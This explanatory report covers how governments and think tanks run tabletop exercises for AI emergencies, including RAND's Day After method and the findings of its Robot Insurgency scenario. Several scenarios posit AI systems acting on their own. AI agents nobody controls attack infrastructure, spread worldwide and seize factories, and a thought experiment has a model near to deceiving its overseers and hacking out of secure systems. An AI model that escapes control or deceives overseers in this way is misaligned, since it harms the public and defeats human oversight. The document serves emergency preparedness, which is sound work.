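# Tabletop exercises and simulated AI emergencies: how governments rehearse their response

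## What is a tabletop exercise, and who holds them for AI emergencies?

A tabletop exercise is a meeting in which people talk through what they would do in an invented emergency, without moving any real staff or equipment. The American research organisation RAND ran one such exercise four times from spring 2025. Players took the roles of the US president's senior security advisers and heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had launched the attack, that nobody controlled the agents, and that the agents had begun to take over factories (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*).

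Armed forces have run wargames for decades, and emergency services rehearse for fires and epidemics. Exercises about AI are newer and mostly small. Think tanks run many of the publicly documented ones, and government agencies, the US Army and AI companies run others. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed that the US government hold such exercises regularly, modeled on its preparations for terrorism and pandemics, so that its response would work in a real crisis.

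### Forms of exercise

An exercise is any organised rehearsal of a response to an invented event. Exercises differ mainly in how much of the real response they include, and so in what they can test.

A tabletop exercise tests the players' understanding. It can reveal that two departments each believe the other is in charge, or that nobody knows whom to phone at an AI company. It cannot show how many hours a power company needs to disconnect its control systems from the internet, because the players don't actually disconnect anything. But tabletop exercises are easy to run. A RAND session lasts two hours and requires no preparation from the players, so RAND can use the same scenario (the invented course of events) with many different groups.

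In a wargame, players make decisions against an opponent or an umpire, and those decisions change what happens next. Someone has to decide the result of each move, by rules or by judgement, which wargamers call adjudication. Players can therefore test a plan in ways that discussion alone doesn't allow. For example, a threat that sounded firm in discussion may look worse once the other side has responded. The value of the test depends on how good the opponent or umpire is.

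A drill tests how quickly and correctly people do a single task, such as calling in the night staff or restoring a server from backup. In a full-scale exercise, many organisations respond together with real staff and equipment, in real time as far as possible. This is the best test of whether the parts of a response fit together, and the most expensive. In the commentary *Train as you fight* (2026), Ian West and Keith Gologorsky call for government agencies to hold more realistic, military-style exercises against cyberattacks, because checklists and response plans alone leave blind spots. The AI exercises on public record have been tabletop exercises and wargames, and have hardly reached that level of realism.

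Organisers use the labels "tabletop exercise" and "wargame" loosely. On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had members of two committees of the House of Representatives play the US government in a crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent that CSIS had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. CSIS's *Red Kraken* calls this a tabletop exercise, while DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, uses both terms. It was closer to a wargame, because the players faced an opponent. RAND has called its sessions "games", but they are tabletop exercises, because the players face a scenario that RAND wrote in advance. The scenario runs over two turns, each a round of briefing, discussion and decision, and the rogue agents appear in the second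 turn whatever the players chose in the first. The sessions therefore cannot show whether any of the players' choices would have worked.

### Training, testing and finding out

An organiser may hold an exercise to train participants, to test an existing plan, or to find out what a plan would need to contain. After-action reports, which record what an exercise showed and what should change, often mix these purposes, though each calls for different evidence.

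Training exercises are meant to change the people who take part. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes a session that opened with the institute's own research on AI risks and then moved on to a crisis, in which participants played government departments and had to work from incomplete intelligence. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, brought together public safety officials, including people from the 9-1-1 emergency service, to discuss how AI could worsen the threats they deal with. Its director said in *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* that the discussions should be "a wake-up call for government officials". To know whether the training worked, someone would have to compare how participants perform before and after it, or compare them with people who never took part.

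A test needs a written plan, and the clearest AI example comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks and infrastructure. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises the agency held to prepare a playbook, a plan agreed in advance that sets out who does what in a given kind of emergency. At the second, CISA tested a draft with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. In such a test, participants may find that a step in the draft makes no sense or that the person it names has no authority to act.

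Most of the other AI exercises are meant to find out what a plan would need. RAND wanted to learn which judgements players try to make in a crisis, which capabilities they wish they had, and which playbooks they think somebody should write. The US Army had a narrower aim in April 2026, when it asked technology executives to identify existing AI tools that could help its cyber defenders. In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held a full-day exercise with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister. *AI National Security Scenarios*, CIGI's report on the exercise, presents its findings as preliminary and as a foundation for more detailed planning.

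One reason for this emphasis is that there has been little to test. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for managing incidents in which people lose control of an AI system, notes that researchers have written a great deal about preventing such incidents but very little about how to respond once one has begun. Wasil and colleagues found in 2024 that the US government's National Preparedness Report did not include AI risks. They recommended first writing plans for specific emergencies, with triggers for activating them, then holding drills, and then revising the plans to fix what went wrong.

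RAND gives another reason. Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of very advanced AI could be so large, and are so uncertain in form, that the US government will probably develop policy mainly through crises rather than in advance. Officials can still work out beforehand what they will want to know and have at hand in a crisis, and a short exercise that many kinds of people can join is a reasonable way to collect ideas about that.

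A tabletop exercise is a weak test of the ideas it produces, because the scenario shapes what players say they lacked. Players facing an attack from an unknown source are likely to ask for better ways to identify the attacker. The exercise doesn't show that those methods would work, or that they deserve funding ahead of something the scenario never called for.

In practice, the same exercise can both train its participants and produce findings. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The organisers designed the sessions to help the officials engage with AI risks, then used the discussions to draw up a list of priorities for crisis preparation.

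### What counts as an AI emergency

CISA used a definition of an AI incident that SecurityWeek quotes in its report on the agency's first exercise. It covers events that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems that the AI enables or creates, or of information on any of them. Someone could, for instance, see or change something they should not, or stop a system from working. The event must also be serious enough to disrupt the system's behaviour and require someone to intervene.

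This suits an agency whose job is to protect networks, but it is narrow because it treats the AI mainly as the target of an attack. If a criminal uses an AI model that is working normally to break into a hospital, then on a strict reading no AI incident has occurred. Most exercises cover more than this. A working definition that fits them is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, helps someone cause it, or is about to do either. An emergency adds time pressure. Wasil and colleagues write of "time-sensitive" threats to national security, which also allows for cases where nothing has gone wrong yet.

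Organisers have most often rehearsed misuse by people, loss of control, and a sudden advance by a rival state.

In a misuse scenario, the AI does what its user wants, and the user causes the emergency. Shamir and colleagues built theirs around FlowGPT, a fictional, government-backed frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that criminals exploit for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable competitor appears. It is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and its developer cannot withdraw it. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The user may also be a state, as in the Army and CSIS exercises, where a hostile power uses AI to attack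 American computer systems.

Loss of control means an AI system acts outside anyone's control and that control is hard to regain. The Los Angeles attack is one version. Wasil and colleagues described another in a thought experiment, rather than an exercise. A company under pressure from competitors lets a new model automate much of its AI research. Tests show that the model is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably, and staff fear that it may soon hack its way out of the company's secure systems. Some want to tell the government but do not know whom to call.

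Some exercises deal with a sudden advance by a rival state rather than an accident or attack. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players responded to intelligence that China's Communist Party would spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI has no agreed definition, but a common one is AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. In the second turn, a leading American company reports that it has reached AGI itself and asks for government support. A longer-running series, Intelligence Rising, also deals with races to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 of its games over four years. Wasil and colleagues describe a quicker route for the rival, in which a foreign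 actor steals the parameters of a powerful American model.

These categories overlap, sometimes by design. In the Los Angeles scenario, players do not know at first whether they face a state, terrorists or a machine. The Institute for Security and Technology began its exercise with a possible loss of control at an AI company, then added signs of foreign interference and the possibility that China had reached AGI.

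### The exercises so far

Two of the larger American exercises included the AI industry. CISA's first AI exercise, in June 2024, lasted four hours. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that more than 50 experts from companies, the US government and foreign governments attended. The Army held the second exercise in its series on 27 April 2026. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) names 12 companies that took part, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and mentions two more industry participants who asked to stay anonymous. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes the scenario as a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an adversary's AI attacks Army networks faster than human defenders can respond.

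| Organiser | Date | Players | Scenario | Runs | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Four years to 2024 | Groups under a facilitator | Races to build advanced AI | 43 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
| CISA, first exercise | June 2024 | More than 50 experts from government and industry | Cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system | 1 | SecurityWeek |
| CISA, second exercise | After June 2024 | AI companies and infrastructure operators | AI security incident, with a draft playbook | 1 | CISA |
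| CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office | Spring 2025 | – | Several possible futures of AI | 1 | CIGI |
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | From spring 2025 | 50 officials, former officials and analysts | Cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls | 4 | Smith and colleagues |
| RAND, Two Moonshots | Report October 2025 | – | Chinese crash programme to reach AGI | 6 | Predd and colleagues |
| RAND, Viral Uplift | Report April 2026 | 119 officials, analysts and specialists | Pandemic from an AI-generated virus | 10 | Shenk and colleagues |
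| US Army | April 2026 | Executives from industry, with military cyber officials | AI-driven attacks on Army networks | 1 | U.S. Army |
| RAND Europe, UK AI Security Institute and Mila (a Quebec research institute) | Report July 2026 | 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three countries | Criminal misuse of a state-backed model | 3 | Shamir and colleagues |
| CSIS | July 2026 | Members of two House committees | Taiwan crisis with AI-enabled cyberattacks | 1 | CSIS |

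The number of players can make an exercise seem to involve more officials than it did. Of the 50 people in Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and 17 were current or former officials. Counting only published runs can understate how many have been held. The four RAND reports in the table cover 23 runs, whereas RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI puts the total at "hundreds" of simulations. Girven, a RAND researcher, has promised reports on further scenarios, including one called Cyber Surprise. Until more of these reports appear, outsiders cannot tell how typical the published runs are.

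Governments publish little about their own exercises. CISA did not disclose what its players faced in June 2024, which Axios describes as standard practice for tabletop exercises, though the agency has since put scenarios from the series on its website. Research institutes wrote the European and Canadian reports. The table lists the British government as a partner in exercises for other countries, and it lists no EU institution or Asian government as an organiser. Because confidentiality is common, their absence as organisers is weak evidence that they do not rehearse.

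AI companies disclose even less. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms have been privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe, including a public and political revolt against AI. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises, while Anthropic declined to comment.

In finance, the G7 group of large economies already rehearses cyber emergencies. On 18 May 2026, its Cyber Expert Group finished an exercise in cross-border coordination that tested improvements identified in earlier simulations and workshops (U.S. Treasury, 2026). The G7 has planned an exercise on AI-driven attacks but has not yet held it. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that G7 finance ministers and central bank governors decided on joint exercises at their October meeting in Bangkok, according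 to a Reuters report cited in Colliander's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (2026). The official communiqué was vaguer, saying in the passage that appears in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, an Italian agency report, that the ministers and governors had discussed the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk and ways to strengthen their collective preparedness. As of 17 October, officials had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

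## How is an AI emergency exercise built, run and analysed?

RAND's AI exercises all use a method called "Day After", as did the European sessions run by RAND Europe and its partners. RAND has described the method in enough detail for others to copy. RAND's American sessions run on a platform named Infinite Potential, which makes the exercises available to groups inside and outside RAND. Around the time the first after-action report came out, in October 2025, Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play across all players, which works out at about 13 players per two-hour session.

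### A two-hour session, step by step

RAND wants ten to 16 players, and sets a date only when it is confident of getting at least ten with varied professional backgrounds. For Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues began with officials whose current or last office worked substantially on AI policy. They added people from agencies with national security duties that AGI might affect, then people recommended by invitees and RAND's AI experts. They wanted both technical specialists and generalists, since both would have a say in a real crisis. Recruiting this way is practical, but it favours people who already take an interest in AI. It is less likely to bring in someone like a deputy treasury secretary who has never thought about AI agents but might well attend the meeting in a real crisis.

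The players form the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator plays the national security advisor and chairs the meeting. The role-play is light. The player in the Treasury seat, for example, speaks for the Treasury's interests but doesn't have to imitate the current secretary. Players do not prepare beforehand. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months ahead, and players assume that technology and politics are much as they are today unless the briefing changes something. This avoids arguments about the distant future, but it also makes scenarios become outdated. The first turn of Robot Insurgency takes place in late 2025 or early 2026, so anyone running it now has to move the date and recheck the assumptions.

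A subject-matter expert opens the first turn with a briefing that mixes invented intelligence reports with public information, and answers questions about the facts. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the government should try to achieve, what it could do, and what each option might lead to. Players start with courses of action already drawn up by their imaginary staffs. At the end, they make a recommendation to the president.

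In the second turn, the crisis usually gets worse, though sometimes it just takes an unexpected direction. The expert briefs the group again and the discussion restarts. In Robot Insurgency, the group learned that nobody controlled the attacking agents, so any plan to retaliate against a government no longer had a target.

The facilitator then asks the players to review their first decisions in light of what they have since learned. A group may notice that it acted on a guess about the attacker, or closed off an option it later needed. In some sessions, the players also ask what someone could have done before the crisis to prevent it or limit the damage, which RAND calls backcasting. This step produces the proposals for the present, but it comes at the end of a very short meeting. Two hours split among 13 players gives each about nine minutes to speak, and briefings reduce that further.

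Throughout the exercise, a notetaker records key issues, missing capabilities and missing playbooks, as well as needs that the discussion implied but no player named. Afterwards, RAND analysts who watched the sessions compare the notes from all the runs and write the after-action report.

### From nuclear weapons to AI agents

RAND developed the method to study the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) used it to explore for the US Air Force how Washington might respond. More than 200 officials, officers, congressional staff, analysts and journalists took part in four series of exercises, in groups of six to 12. On "the day of", a group dealt with a change in the nuclear situation, such as the loss of central control over the Soviet arsenal. On "the day after", somebody had used a nuclear weapon. For "the day before",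 the group went back months or years and considered policies that might have averted the crisis. Each step ended with a memo to the president.

The researchers had rejected a questionnaire, partly because the answers would depend too much on the wording of the questions. They also rejected a two-sided game, with one group playing the United States and another a new nuclear power. It would have tested the players' ideas against each other, but every game might have taken a different course, which would have made the groups hard to compare. Running the games would also have distracted the researchers from watching the players. RAND still avoided two-sided games in its AI exercises, where every group gets the same second turn.

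In 1995 RAND adapted the method to cyberattacks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an exercise for the US Defense Department. More than 170 people played it as it evolved. In the story, set in 2000, Iran threatened Saudi Arabia and attacked computer systems there and in the United States. A session lasted about four hours. Several groups played at the same time, each revising a draft memo of issues and options for the president, and they compared results after every step.

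The AI version is half as long, and "the day before" is now optional. The shorter format has a drawback, because revising a memo makes a group settle on a wording and leaves a record that the players themselves approved. Reports on the AI exercises depend much more on what the notetaker wrote down.

### Design choices that change the result

The scenario's writers have the most influence on an exercise. Molander and colleagues considered four scenarios: a Gulf crisis, a Chinese attack on Taiwan, a Russian crime organisation smuggling nuclear material to Iran, and a revolution in Mexico. They chose the Gulf because they thought senior players would find it most credible and because they could reuse a structure they had tested in the nuclear exercises. Their client had also asked them to study defence, and a war with China would have tempted players to discuss American cyberattacks instead.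 These reasons are sensible, but they don't show that the Gulf crisis was the most likely of the four.

The team also acknowledged that it had packed the more severe cyber threats it had come across into one short period. In most groups, players came to see the threat as more serious during the session. The exercise cannot show whether they had learned something true about weak networks or were reacting to an unusually bad week.

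Writers can at least make their assumptions easier to check. Heath and Lane (2019), in *Science-Based Scenario Design*, found that scenarios for defence decisions were often implausible and relied on opaque methods and unsupported assumptions, because writers lacked guidance on nonmilitary factors. Shamir and colleagues based their European scenario on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks. Outsiders can compare the scenario with the review, although someone still had to choose which risk to dramatise.

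Supplying courses of action saves time and gives players who are new to the subject something to argue about, but it can also put the organisers' ideas into the findings. The designers of the 1995 exercise introduced a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a protected core of systems that would keep the country running during an attack. Molander and colleagues report that players found the concept very attractive, although one group called it neither feasible nor affordable. The team recommended studying whether it was feasible. Support for an option the organisers supplied is weaker evidence than an idea that several groups reach unprompted, and readers can tell the two apart only if the organisers publish the options they gave players.

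If moves have consequences, someone has to adjudicate them. Under rigid adjudication, the organisers write rules beforehand. For example, they might give an order to shut down a data centre a 60% chance of working within a day, then roll dice to settle it. Every group faces the same odds and outsiders can inspect them, but someone had to invent the 60%. Under free adjudication, an umpire judges each move. A good umpire can handle a plan nobody foresaw, but the result then depends on that person's beliefs about AI, and there is little experience to correct those beliefs. A compromise is to write two versions of the second turn and let each group's first decision determine which one it gets. Players then see a consequence of their decision, and groups on the same branch remain comparable, but with only four runs there may be just two on each branch.

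What an exercise shows also depends on how much time and preparation the players get. For a workshop on future risks, CISA (2023) advised organisers to send participants their scenario at least a week ahead. The tabletop exercise in RAND's *A Wargame Method for Assessing Risk and Resilience of Military Command-and-Control Organizations* takes one or two days, with a preparation session beforehand and measures for comparing command structures. Unprepared players show what officials know offhand, which is useful for understanding the first hours of a crisis, while prepared players can bring the relevant law with them. If players in a two-hour exercise conclude that nobody has the authority to act, there may be a gap in the law, or they may not have remembered the statute.

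Where players are located can change an exercise's findings. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a NATO exercise in which some players took part in Poland and others joined remotely from their home countries. They had difficulty synchronising their responses across time zones, a problem that allies would face in a real crisis but players in one room would not.

### Finding scenarios through hazard analysis

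Scenario writers can start from a story that worries them, or they can take a system and work out how it could fail. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applies Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method engineers use in aviation, rail and other hazardous industries. He proposes it for AI companies, whose safety frameworks mention workshops and expert forecasts but describe no systematic way to identify hazards. STPA suits exercises because it covers people and organisations as well as software.

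The analyst first lists the losses that the people concerned cannot accept, such as deaths in hospital, and then the hazards, which are conditions that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. Next, the analyst maps which orders each person, team or program can give and what information comes back. For every order, the analyst considers four ways it could go wrong, and finally looks for the causes.

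Suppose a government can tell a cloud company to switch off an AI service that hospitals use. The four possibilities yield four different crises:

| How the order goes wrong | Invented example | What players have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Two ministries each wait for the other | Who gives the order |
| Giving it causes harm | Some hospitals have no paper backup | Which hospitals to leave connected |
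| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong sequence | The company wipes its servers before investigators copy the logs | Whether to secure evidence first |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | The service restarts while rogue copies are still running | What proof of safety to demand |

A writer who began with a story about a rogue AI would probably think of the first row and could easily miss the third. The analysis doesn't show how likely each failure is, so the organisers still have to choose among them. It can also take a lot of work. In a Google pilot study that Mylius cites, two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known about them earlier. To limit the work, organisers can begin with the most serious loss, or with a single order as in the table.

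### A worked example

In a hypothetical exercise, a country of ten million people rehearses this failure a year ahead. Twelve officials play the ministers of health, interior, justice, defence, finance and energy; the heads of the cyber agency, intelligence service, police and telecoms regulator; the prime minister's spokesperson; and a government lawyer. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and an engineer gives the briefings. The crisis unfolds through two injects, pieces of new information that players receive during an exercise.

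The first inject is set at 7 a.m. on a Monday. AI agents that manage staff rotas and supplies at 40 hospitals have started cancelling operations and locking out administrators. Nobody knows whether a hacker is directing them. The cloud company can switch them all off within an hour, but nine hospitals cannot run their emergency wards without the system. The ministers' staffs offer a choice between switching everything off and keeping the nine hospitals connected while investigators trace the source. The group has to choose before anyone has established who or what caused the attack.

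By the second inject it is Wednesday, and investigators have found no hacker. Copies of the agents are running on servers in two other countries, rented with money from a hospital supplier's account. One country's government will shut down the servers on its territory tonight, but only if it sees the logs, which contain patient records. The players must decide whether to send them.

The second inject has to make sense whatever the group chose on Monday, so the writers decide that the copies escaped on Sunday night, before the first briefing. A group that ordered an immediate shutdown gets no benefit from it and may feel cheated. In a wargame, an umpire could let a quick shutdown reduce the number of copies, but would need some basis for deciding by how much.

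The notetaker's sheet might contain the following:

| Moment | What happens at the table | What the notetaker records |
|---|---|---|
| First turn | Seven players want everything off; five suspect a hacker and want to trace the source first | Key issue: is a person directing the agents? |
| First turn | The interior and justice ministers each think the other must sign the order | Playbook: who signs, and who stands in |
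| First turn | Nobody knows how long the other 31 hospitals can work on paper | Capability, implied: a current list of backup arrangements |
| Second turn | The lawyer isn't sure the records may go abroad; the group sends them anyway | Playbook: sharing evidence in an emergency. Check the law |
| Looking back | Eight players wish they had secured the logs on Monday | Playbook: copy evidence before a shutdown |

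If there is time left, the facilitator asks the group to imagine it is a year earlier. Someone might then propose that hospitals practise working on paper for a day before they buy such a system.

### From notes to findings

Suppose the government repeats the exercise with three more groups. The confusion over the signature comes up in all four sessions, and the problem with patient records in only one. There is a stronger case for including the signature in the report. But the patient records problem may still belong there, because the group that raised it may have been the only one with an experienced lawyer.

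The sessions in RAND's reports are also hard to compare. Smith and colleagues note that players discussed the public's reaction in two of the four Robot Insurgency sessions, but don't say which two. A reader therefore can't tell whether officials worry about the public more than analysts do, even though all 11 players in the fourth session were current or former officials and 11 of the 12 in the third were analysts. The team also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between sessions to sharpen the discussion. These changes probably improved the later sessions, but could also explain any differences between them and the earlier ones.

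Molander and colleagues instead summarised each of the seven groups at their June 1995 session separately. One group, for instance, wanted the government to take a less ambitious role in protecting national networks, while another wanted a leader in the president's office. Separate summaries take up more space, but they preserve disagreements that a pooled list of findings can hide.

Analysts also have to judge what counts as an implied need. If nobody knows which hospitals can run on paper records, one analyst may write down "a national list" and another "better hospital backups", which would cost far more. Having two people sort the same notes separately would show how much a finding depends on the analyst. Analysts should check factual claims as well. If the law is already clear that the interior minister signs, the problem is that two ministers didn't know it, and the government needs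 a briefing rather than a new law.

Once RAND has enough runs of a single scenario, it plans to look for trends and use them to judge which policies the US government should pursue. More runs would show more reliably which policies players prefer, but would not show whether those policies work.

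## What did people playing the US National Security Council find they lacked?

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise began with an attack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A fictional intelligence assessment described similar attacks worldwide. The players had to advise the president on how to respond without knowing who the attacker was, and on how to prevent another attack.

Smith and colleagues wanted a scenario that would cover both a state attacking with AI agents and agents acting on their own, since a government would probably first experience either as a cyberattack. They focused on loss of control because of the possible scale of the harm, though they acknowledge that nobody knows how it might happen. The exercise is therefore not evidence that such an attack is likely. Some of the funding came from donors, including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, who support a lot of work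 on catastrophic AI risks. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

### Why the attacker's identity mattered so much

In all four sessions, players debated who or what was most likely responsible, and their advice depended on the answer. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also keep China from moving elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they thought the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was an uncontrolled AI, they wanted to start working with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

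The United States can't easily mobilise against China while asking China to help defend the world's networks. Players also couldn't safely act on the most likely explanation. If a group thought there was a 60% chance that China was responsible and acted on that, it would still run a 40% risk of confronting a country whose help it needed.

Smith and colleagues call the options mutually exclusive, but the conflict they describe is mainly between confronting China and cooperating with it. The responses to terrorists and to a rogue AI both involve Chinese help, and a government could probably start both at once. Evidence that ruled China in or out might therefore have given players much of the benefit of attribution, even if they still couldn't name the attacker.

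Players also wanted to know who had built or owned the agents, and whether the attack was deliberate. Answering one question may not answer the other. Investigators might trace the agents to a company in Shanghai but still not know whether the company released them on government orders, the company lost control of them during a test, or a criminal stole them, because the code could look the same in all three cases.

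Players wanted the government to be able to capture copies of the agents and analyse them quickly. The government would need help from the owners of the affected networks, because it has only limited means of observing what an AI system does on them. Many players noted that most AI specialists work in the private sector, and some suggested a standing partnership with AI companies instead of a government team. A partnership would give the government skills it lacks, but it would be awkward if the agents turned out to run on a partner's model, because the company would then be investigating its own product.

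Players in every session suggested spending more on attribution, which is unsurprising because the scenario hides the attacker. The wide differences between the possible responses are a more useful result.

The exercise did not test how good attribution would have to be. Players received confirmation in the second turn that the agents had acted on their own, so no group had to decide whether to act on a finding that might be mistaken. Real investigators may take months, disagree with each other or get it wrong.

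### What players would do whoever was to blame

Players looked for what they called "no-regret" responses, actions that made sense against any attacker. They would strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets, particularly the systems commanders use to communicate and give orders. They would isolate data centres the attacker might have compromised. They also wanted plans for neutralising robots, drones and self-driving vehicles that might become dangerous.

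The label is a little too favourable, because some of these actions can do harm even though they don't depend on who the attacker is. If the government cuts off a data centre, it also cuts off any hospital or bank that relies on it. The players expected their emergency measures to have large social and economic side effects, and asked for estimates that nobody could give them.

RAND has since held games about economic disruption itself. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 of them, more than the 20 runs of Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift combined. The games cover a period when economic stability, social legitimacy and technical control might all collapse. But advanced AI causes the disruption in them, so they may be of limited help to an official who wants to estimate the cost of losing certain data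 centres for a week.

Players in all four sessions also worried about further attacks. Not knowing whether more were coming pushed them towards aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. This pressure to act at once made their position harder, because their uncertainty about the attacker was a reason to wait.

Quickly analysing the weakness the attacker used would have eased the second problem but not solved the first. If investigators trace the attack to a fault in one brand of industrial controller, engineers can look for that controller elsewhere and disconnect it, whoever was behind the attack. Players in one session wanted this ability as part of a broader investment in cyberdefence.

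### Shutting down some machines but not all

All four groups wanted to shut down cyber-physical systems that the attacker might have infected. These are systems in which software controls something physical, such as a pump or a car. All four also doubted that the United States could carry out a large-scale shutdown, and wanted to know whether it could switch off only the riskiest systems instead.

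To target a shutdown, the government would need to know which systems are in use across the country, who runs them and which are vulnerable. Players didn't have this information, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. The list includes water and energy, but it doesn't specify which pumping stations to disconnect or how long a city can manage without them.

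Players expected the government to work through the companies that make, sell and operate the robots. Some of these companies could be abroad, because the United States may have imported many of its robots. Players were unsure how to arrange this cooperation at short notice. Whether officials can legally order a company to comply is a separate question.

A shutdown command also has to work. An attacker who controls a robot may be able to block a command sent over the network, so some players suggested building physical switches into the systems. A physical switch is harder to disable remotely, but someone has to reach it, which is slow if there are thousands of delivery robots on the streets. In two sessions, players considered what the government could have done beforehand and discussed putting shutdown switches in many networked products, but they raised concerns about security and civil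 rights. A remote switch that can stop every car of a certain make would be a tempting target for an attacker, and a government could misuse it.

The invitation list may explain some of the players' uncertainty. Smith and colleagues say they invited officials from the Departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence community. They don't mention the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, or the Department of Energy. Officials from those departments regularly deal with infrastructure operators, so they might have known more about what the government could disconnect, or might have confirmed that nobody knows.

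### Once players learned about the agents

In the second turn, players had the attribution they had wanted, but many thought an effective response might still be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. The scenario specified that the agents spread around the world before the second briefing, so this isn't evidence of how far real agents could get in a week.

All four groups wanted to attack the agents but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. The stronger options would also destroy equipment that people needed for recovery.

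In every session, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI, and asked for a plan to keep developing it while under attack. Such a plan could conflict with the plan to isolate data centres, because the defenders would need computing power too. Someone would have to decide beforehand which data centres to protect for the defenders' use.

Every group also recommended measures that required coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Players in only one of the four sessions pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials couldn't rely on ordinary channels, and asked for a secure means of communication. The other three groups' plans would also have failed without working communications.

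All four groups expected that the agents had damaged critical infrastructure, perhaps beyond easy recovery, and wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. They imagined resetting the infrastructure to these backups. This would work only if the backups were out of the agents' reach and operators could check that they were clean.

Players in all four sessions considered cooperation with China vital at this point. They wanted a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI, set up in advance so that officials on both sides would already understand the danger. They also feared that China or another state would exploit the crisis, and asked for ways to deter it. Nobody played China, so the sessions did not test whether Beijing would have responded or believed what it was told. A US government that had spent the previous week mobilising against China would have found Beijing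 harder to persuade.

The agents in the scenario did not communicate, and players had to guess at their goals. The players wanted to better understand what might motivate a rogue AI and how to talk to one. They also wanted rules of engagement, which set out when and how forces may act, for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks. It's hard to say what that understanding or those rules would contain. An agent may have no goal that a government could bargain over, and studying one model may reveal little about another.

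In the first turn, players in two sessions mainly wanted to prevent public panic from hindering their response. By the second turn, they were also considering how people might protect themselves. Some players thought the threat might justify something like civil defence, with civilians destroying dangerous machines. Others warned that vigilantes could wreck systems the country needed to end the crisis. Neither group settled the argument, but both wanted a plan for public messaging. That plan would be hard to write without first deciding what to ask people to do.

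### Seventeen officials and 33 analysts

The players were supposed to be cabinet-level officials, but two-thirds of them were analysts. Smith and colleagues list the four groups as follows:

| Players | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
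| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Outside the fourth session, there were six officials among 39 players.

How much this matters depends on the finding. Readers can judge for themselves the argument that the United States can't confront China and work closely with it at the same time, whether a junior analyst or a former deputy secretary makes it. But judging whether the government is poor at shutting down cyber-physical systems requires knowing what it can do, and an analyst may not know of a classified programme, or of an arrangement between one agency and a few large companies.

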